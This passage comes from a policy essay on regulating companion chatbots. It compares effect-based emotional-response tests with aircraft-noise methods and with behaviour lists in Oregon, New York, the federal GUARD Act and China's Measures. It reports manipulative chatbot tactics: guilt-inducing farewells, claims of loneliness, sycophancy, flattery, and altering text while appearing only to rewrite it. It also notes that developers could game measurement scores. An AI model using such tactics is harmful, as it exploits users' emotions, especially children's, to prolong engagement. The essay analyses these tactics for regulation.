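Of these percentages, WHO's came from expert judgement, the courts' from a series of cases, and the odour panel's from a convention, so none came from the data alone. They tend to be lower for more serious reactions, from 50 per cent for noticing a smell to 3 per cent for badly disturbed sleep. The earlier suggestion that a court accept a smaller share of users for stronger effects fits this pattern.

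### How far the comparison holds

A laboratory can give every panel member the same diluted gas, and a survey firm can show everyone the same label. People who live near an airport hear different amounts of noise, because some have double glazing and others spend the summer in the garden, but researchers can estimate the decibel level outside any home without asking anyone how they feel. A chatbot, by contrast, writes its condolence for one person, in reply to what she has just said, and no instrument measures the emotional force of the words independently of people's reactions.

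This difference matters most after the survey. Once researchers have a curve, an airport can check its compliance by calculating decibels. A chatbot maker would need a text score instead, such as an LLM judge's rating, and a curve showing what share of users respond emotionally at each score. The maker could then lower the score without making its replies less moving, as in the earlier condolence example.

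Airports have a milder version of this problem. Gjestland reports that doubling the number of flights increases annoyance as much as an extra 1.8 decibels would, even if the average noise level stays the same. An airport could therefore annoy more people at the same average by replacing each loud flight with two quieter ones, but it can't lower its true average without making less noise.

Chatbot rules should also treat individual differences in nearly the opposite way from aircraft noise rules. *Reply to Guski, Schreckenberg, Schuemer, Brink and Stansfeld* argues that personal sensitivity and attitudes are essentially useless for regulating aircraft noise, because regulators don't know them in advance and aircraft fly over everyone. A chatbot often has relevant information about its user, which a single average for all users would ignore. This is why the earlier rule was to choose the population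 based on the information the system had.

### What a chatbot test could borrow

The noise survey asks residents to rate the airport's noise as a whole over a year, not each aircraft. Because every AI output is different, a survey could similarly ask people who have used the same companion app for a month how strongly it has affected their feelings, from 0 to 10. Counting only answers of 8 or more would exclude momentary irritation, as Schultz's cut-off was meant to do. But the app would need a trial before release, and people might forget brief reactions that the statutes arguably include.

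Researchers would also have to decide whether to count people who had hardly used the app. Noise researchers face a similar choice about homes where aircraft are barely audible. In *Key Aspects for Survey Data Processing and Statistical Analysis When Modelling Exposure-Annoyance Relationships*, Brink, Schäffer and Schreckenberg (2025) recommend leaving out people exposed to less than about 30 to 40 decibels, because including them can distort the exposure-annoyance curve.

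Chatbot tests could borrow the reference stimulus from odour testing. Every panel could also rate the same few recorded messages, whose usual response rates researchers know from large samples. If a panel reacted much more strongly than usual to those messages, the tester would know that its members or the questionnaire were unusual. This could reveal differences like the one between postal surveys and interviews. The tester should use the reference to adjust or reject a whole panel, not to remove sensitive people, who may be the ones the law is meant to protect. As with n-butanol, a panel that reacts normally to the reference messages might still react unusually to something else, such as flirtation.

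The most useful idea from advertising surveys is a control that differs only in the disputed element. The control in the four-week trial described earlier was a version of the app with a neutral style throughout. A narrower control, identical to the ordinary app except for an instruction never to say that it is lonely, would show whether expressions of loneliness affect users. Conversations would still differ, but everyone in a group would use an app with the same instructions, which is probably as close as a chatbot test can come to showing everyone the same label.

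## Rules that name chatbot behaviour instead of the user's reaction

Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures against certain chatbot replies when a minor wants to end a conversation, including unsolicited messages of "simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment". An auditor can look for these messages in a transcript without asking any child how they felt. Testing whether an app's expressions of loneliness affect users would take two versions of the app and hundreds of volunteers.

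### What a rule can be based on

*Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts American bills by how they define a companion chatbot. Some definitions, like SB 243's, depend on what the system can do, while others depend on how it behaves or what its developer intended. Some bills on chatbots in general also use the number of users to decide which chatbots they cover. Utah's and Nebraska's, for example, cover human-like chatbots that minors are likely to use and that have at least a million monthly users.

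None of the companion categories depends on what the user feels. The closest item on the chart is a Pennsylvania bill that depends on what the user believes. It covers mental-health chatbots that lead users to reasonably believe they are receiving treatment. Adding effect brings the number of possible bases for a rule to five.

| Basis | Example | What an examiner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | SB 243's core definition: the system can sustain a relationship | Tests of what the system can do |
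| Behaviour | Oregon's limit on pleas when a minor says goodbye | Transcripts |
| Intent | Oregon's limit on rewards meant to prolong a minor's use | Company documents and design instructions |
| Effect | The emotional-response exemptions in California and Washington | Evidence about users |
| Scale | China's safety assessment at 100,000 monthly users | A user count |

A bill's category can change as legislators amend it. The chart, from February 2026, lists Washington's HB 2225 as based on behaviour and the federal GUARD Act as based on intent. Washington's legislators then switched to a definition based on capability, and a Senate committee rewrote the GUARD Act to use one based on behaviour. *The Chatbot Moment*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, the non-profit where Gluck works, warns that small changes in a definition can greatly alter which products a bill covers.

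### Oregon and New York

Oregon and New York define a companion in almost the same way. Under SB 1546 and the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), the system must remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. It must also be designed to simulate a relationship, so intent matters too. Because all three behaviours are required, a developer could avoid both definitions by removing one of them. For example, an app that tells users every night that it loves them, but never asks an unprompted question about emotions, would not qualify as a companion in either state.

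SB 1546 lists conduct that operators must try to prevent when they know or have reason to believe that a user is a minor. Some of it is easy to recognise, such as an explicit claim to be human. Rewards delivered "with the purpose of" reinforcing behaviour or maximising time spent are harder to recognise, because a transcript can show the reward but not the purpose. The goodbye clause also covers any other attempt to "arouse guilt or sympathy". It can apply even if the child feels no guilt, but someone must decide whether the message was meant to arouse those feelings.

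The governor signed SB 1546 on 31 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on artificial intelligence companions*. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

New York went further in October 2026, when Governor Hochul signed a law that bans a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for children (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closes the gap in the 2025 definition by covering nearly any generative AI system that converses in natural language, in writing or by voice. Its restrictions also apply to adults until the operator has checked their age. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

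Several of the twelve features concern emotion. A covered system may not suggest that it experiences human emotions, imply that it has a personal relationship with the user, make emotional appeals, flatter the user or bring up the user's emotions unprompted. It also may not use personal information that the user supplied more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. An auditor could check this last rule from timestamps, but would first need a definition of personal information.

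The law's ban on deception about the system's mechanical nature is closer to an effect test. It defines such deception as output with the "capacity or tendency to deceive" minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors". This judges output by its tendency to affect a vulnerable group, an approach the California court in *Lavie* refused to take for ordinary advertising. But the ban concerns false beliefs, so an examiner could ask children whether they think the speaker is alive and mark the answers right or wrong.

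### The federal bill

The original GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, defined an AI companion as a chatbot "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously passed a revised bill on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by the senator's office. The revised bill, which has not become law, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify that every companion user is an adult.

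The rewritten text, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), drops the reference to design. A chatbot now counts as a companion if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction in one of several ways. These include showing persistent affection towards the user, having a lasting persona and presenting itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity, or engaging "in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user".

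That last route depends partly on what the user does. A woman who confides in her speaker could help to make it an AI companion, while a less talkative owner of the same model would not. EFF, a digital-rights group, sees a similar problem with business bots, arguing that a customer-service chatbot could meet the definition because it recognises frustration and replies with empathy. The bill excludes systems that give only contextualised replies and can't go beyond a narrow purpose. That would probably exempt a simple airline bot, but might not exempt one built on a general language model.

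### China's mixture

China's Interim Measures came into force on 15 July 2026 and use nearly every basis in the table. They cover services that simulate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction, and exclude customer service, work assistants and question-answering tools that don't do this, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The Measures regulate intent by barring providers from designing a service to replace real social contact. They also regulate behaviour by requiring a service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, rather than obstruct the exit by continuing to talk.

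Other provisions depend on effects. Providers may not induce emotional dependency or damage users' real relationships. They also may not generate content for minors that may lead them to "experience extreme emotions", as worded in the Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). This is more specific than the American phrase because it specifies the group (minors), sets a minimum strength ("extreme") and requires only that the content "may" have the effect. But a regulator would still have to decide how strong an emotion must be to count as extreme.

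The Measures also require providers to notice users' emotions as they happen and, if a user shows extreme emotions, to generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help. A text service would have to infer emotions from the user's messages, so it could miss someone who is in despair but doesn't express it in their messages.

A provider must submit a safety assessment before launch, whatever its size, and again on reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The law firm Han Kun (2025) analysed the draft and considered these triggers easy to judge, but found others open to interpretation, such as a "significant change" to the service. A user count is the most reliable measure in any of these rules, but it doesn't show how anyone feels. It makes sense as a trigger because even a rare reaction affects many people on a large service.

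### Is behaviour easier to measure?

Researchers have already turned companion behaviour into categories that a coder can apply. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, the research behind the Harvard experiments described earlier, analysed 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps. They found six tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
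- hinting at something the user will miss
- claiming to be neglected
- pressing the user for an answer
- ignoring the goodbye
- describing physically holding the user back

About 37 per cent of the replies used at least one of them. If the farewells were independent, the margin of error would be less than 3 percentage points, much smaller than a panel of 100 people can give for a single message.

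The researchers then tested the tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and curiosity and anger explained the increase better than enjoyment did. This is stronger evidence than the coding alone because it links specific wording to an effect on people. But the main outcome was how long people stayed in the chat, so the experiment doesn't give an elicitation rate.

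*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) is one of two benchmarks that code a wider range of behaviour. Its 368 prompts cover 31 companionship behaviours, such as a user naming the chatbot or calling it a friend. Kaffee et al. classified replies from four models as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neutral, and reinforcement was much more common in all four. But a single reply can both reinforce companionship and maintain boundaries, as OpenAI's example of a good reply to a lonely user does.

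*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to bring out six manipulative patterns, including sycophancy, attempts to befriend the user and claims to human qualities. LLM judges found such patterns in 48 per cent of replies on average, ranging from 13 per cent for sycophancy to 79 per cent for "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while appearing only to rewrite it. Those models are now old, and rates from prompts written to provoke the patterns are weak evidence of how often they occur in ordinary use.

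Coders can also disagree about behaviour. They are likely to agree less when a text only suggests an emotion, as in the French study of emotional passages. They would probably agree that "I'm lonely without you" simulates loneliness, but they might disagree about "I'll just wait here, then."

A behaviour test is easier to run than a test of users' reactions. An auditor could use a script to say goodbye to a smart speaker 400 times, without recruiting volunteers who are lonely, bereaved or under 18. If none of the 400 replies contained a plea to stay, the true rate for that script would probably be below 0.75 per cent. The auditor could repeat the test the day after a model update.

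An audit can still miss a rare behaviour. If the speaker pleads at 1 in 200 goodbyes, the auditor has about a 13 per cent chance of seeing no pleas in 400 goodbyes, yet 50,000 children who say goodnight to it every evening would hear about 250 pleas a night. Oregon's law requires "reasonable measures", so some of these pleas could occur without breaching it. New York's law has no such wording, although an operator could argue that an occasional plea is not a "design feature".

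### Notice against coverage

Operators can learn from a list of prohibited behaviours what they must not build before they release a chatbot, whereas the results of a test of users' feelings can vary from panel to panel. This advance notice is much of what the Reason Foundation wanted from Washington. But a list gives clear notice only if its terms are clear. Gluck told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which raises the question of "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

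Industry groups have objected to both kinds of rule. According to a California Assembly analysis, the California Broadband & Video Association called California's capability definition too broad and recommended New York's instead. But Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the Business Council of New York State called the chatbot definition in New York's newer bill overly broad. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* quotes a lobbyist who also described a rule about behaviour as "subjective". That rule would have restricted companions that put validating a user's beliefs ahead of accuracy. These objections are partly about how much a law covers, so more precise wording alone wouldn't satisfy everyone.

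Lists also leave out some tactics. Oregon's goodbye clause covers distress, loneliness, abandonment, guilt and sympathy, but not curiosity, which a companion arouses when it answers a goodbye with "Before you go, I took a photo today. Want to see it?" De Freitas and colleagues had already recorded this tactic. China's rule against obstructing a user's exit would probably cover it, because that rule applies regardless of which emotion the message arouses.

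One remedy is to let a regulator extend the list, as in New York, where the attorney general can use regulations to add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026), an article on regulating these services in China, proposes a definition that combines a general description with listed examples. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) goes further and recommends an open-ended duty of care, arguing that the risks of companion chatbots are hard to predict because they emerge from billions of everyday interactions. That is a good reason not to rely on a list alone, but a duty of care gives a speaker manufacturer even less certainty before release than the emotional-response clause does.

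An effect-based rule covers a new tactic as soon as it affects people, and a company can't avoid the rule by rewording a message if users still react the same way. California already has such a rule for websites. According to another California Assembly analysis, the state's privacy law defines a "dark pattern" as an interface with the "substantial effect" of impairing a user's autonomy or choice, "as further defined by regulation". Regulators can therefore specify which practices have that effect. Neither chatbot law assigns an agency to do this for emotional responses.

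The two approaches can also work in sequence, as they do for aircraft noise. Researchers would run experiments to find which behaviours strongly affect which users, a regulator would list those behaviours, and auditors would then only need to check transcripts. Researchers would have to repeat the experiments, because developers will look for unlisted behaviours that have the same effect.

### The smart speaker under each rule

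Oregon's SB 1546 exempts any stand-alone device that works as a speaker and voice-command interface, with no condition about relationships or emotions. Makers of smart speakers can therefore be certain they are exempt without any testing, but this law doesn't protect a child whose speaker begs her not to leave.

New York's 2025 definition doesn't cover the speaker while its memory is off, because a companion must retain information from earlier conversations. The 2026 law does cover the speaker, because it converses by voice and isn't limited to a narrow purpose. Under the federal bill, the owner's remark about her mother's death is an emotional disclosure, so coverage would depend on whether a few consoling sentences simulate an emotional interaction. China's Measures would probably cover a speaker that consoled its owner every evening, but not one that mainly answered questions.

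The table compares the emotional-response test with New York's 2026 list for several of the speaker's possible outputs. In each case, the user is a child, or an adult whose age the operator hasn't checked.

| Output | Likely to elicit an emotional response? | On New York's list? |
|---|---|---|
| "Your flight has been cancelled" | Probably | No |
| A recorded lullaby | Probably, by calming the child | No |
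| "I'm so sorry, that must be heartbreaking" | Probably, if the user has just mentioned a death | Arguably, if it suggests that the speaker feels sorrow |
| "How was the funeral?", two weeks later | Probably | Yes, because it uses old personal information |
| "I'll be lonely when you go" | Perhaps only in a few users | Yes |
| "You have swimming at four", from yesterday's conversation | Probably not | Arguably, because it also uses old personal information |

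The first two rows support using the list, since nobody seems to have wanted flight notices or lullabies to trigger companion-chatbot duties. The message about loneliness also supports it, because New York bans that message however few people respond to it emotionally.

New York's twelve-hour limit catches the funeral question by its timestamp, even though the question's wording is nearly neutral. But the same limit may stop the speaker from reminding a child about her swimming lesson, and it would not protect the owner once she had proved that she was an adult.
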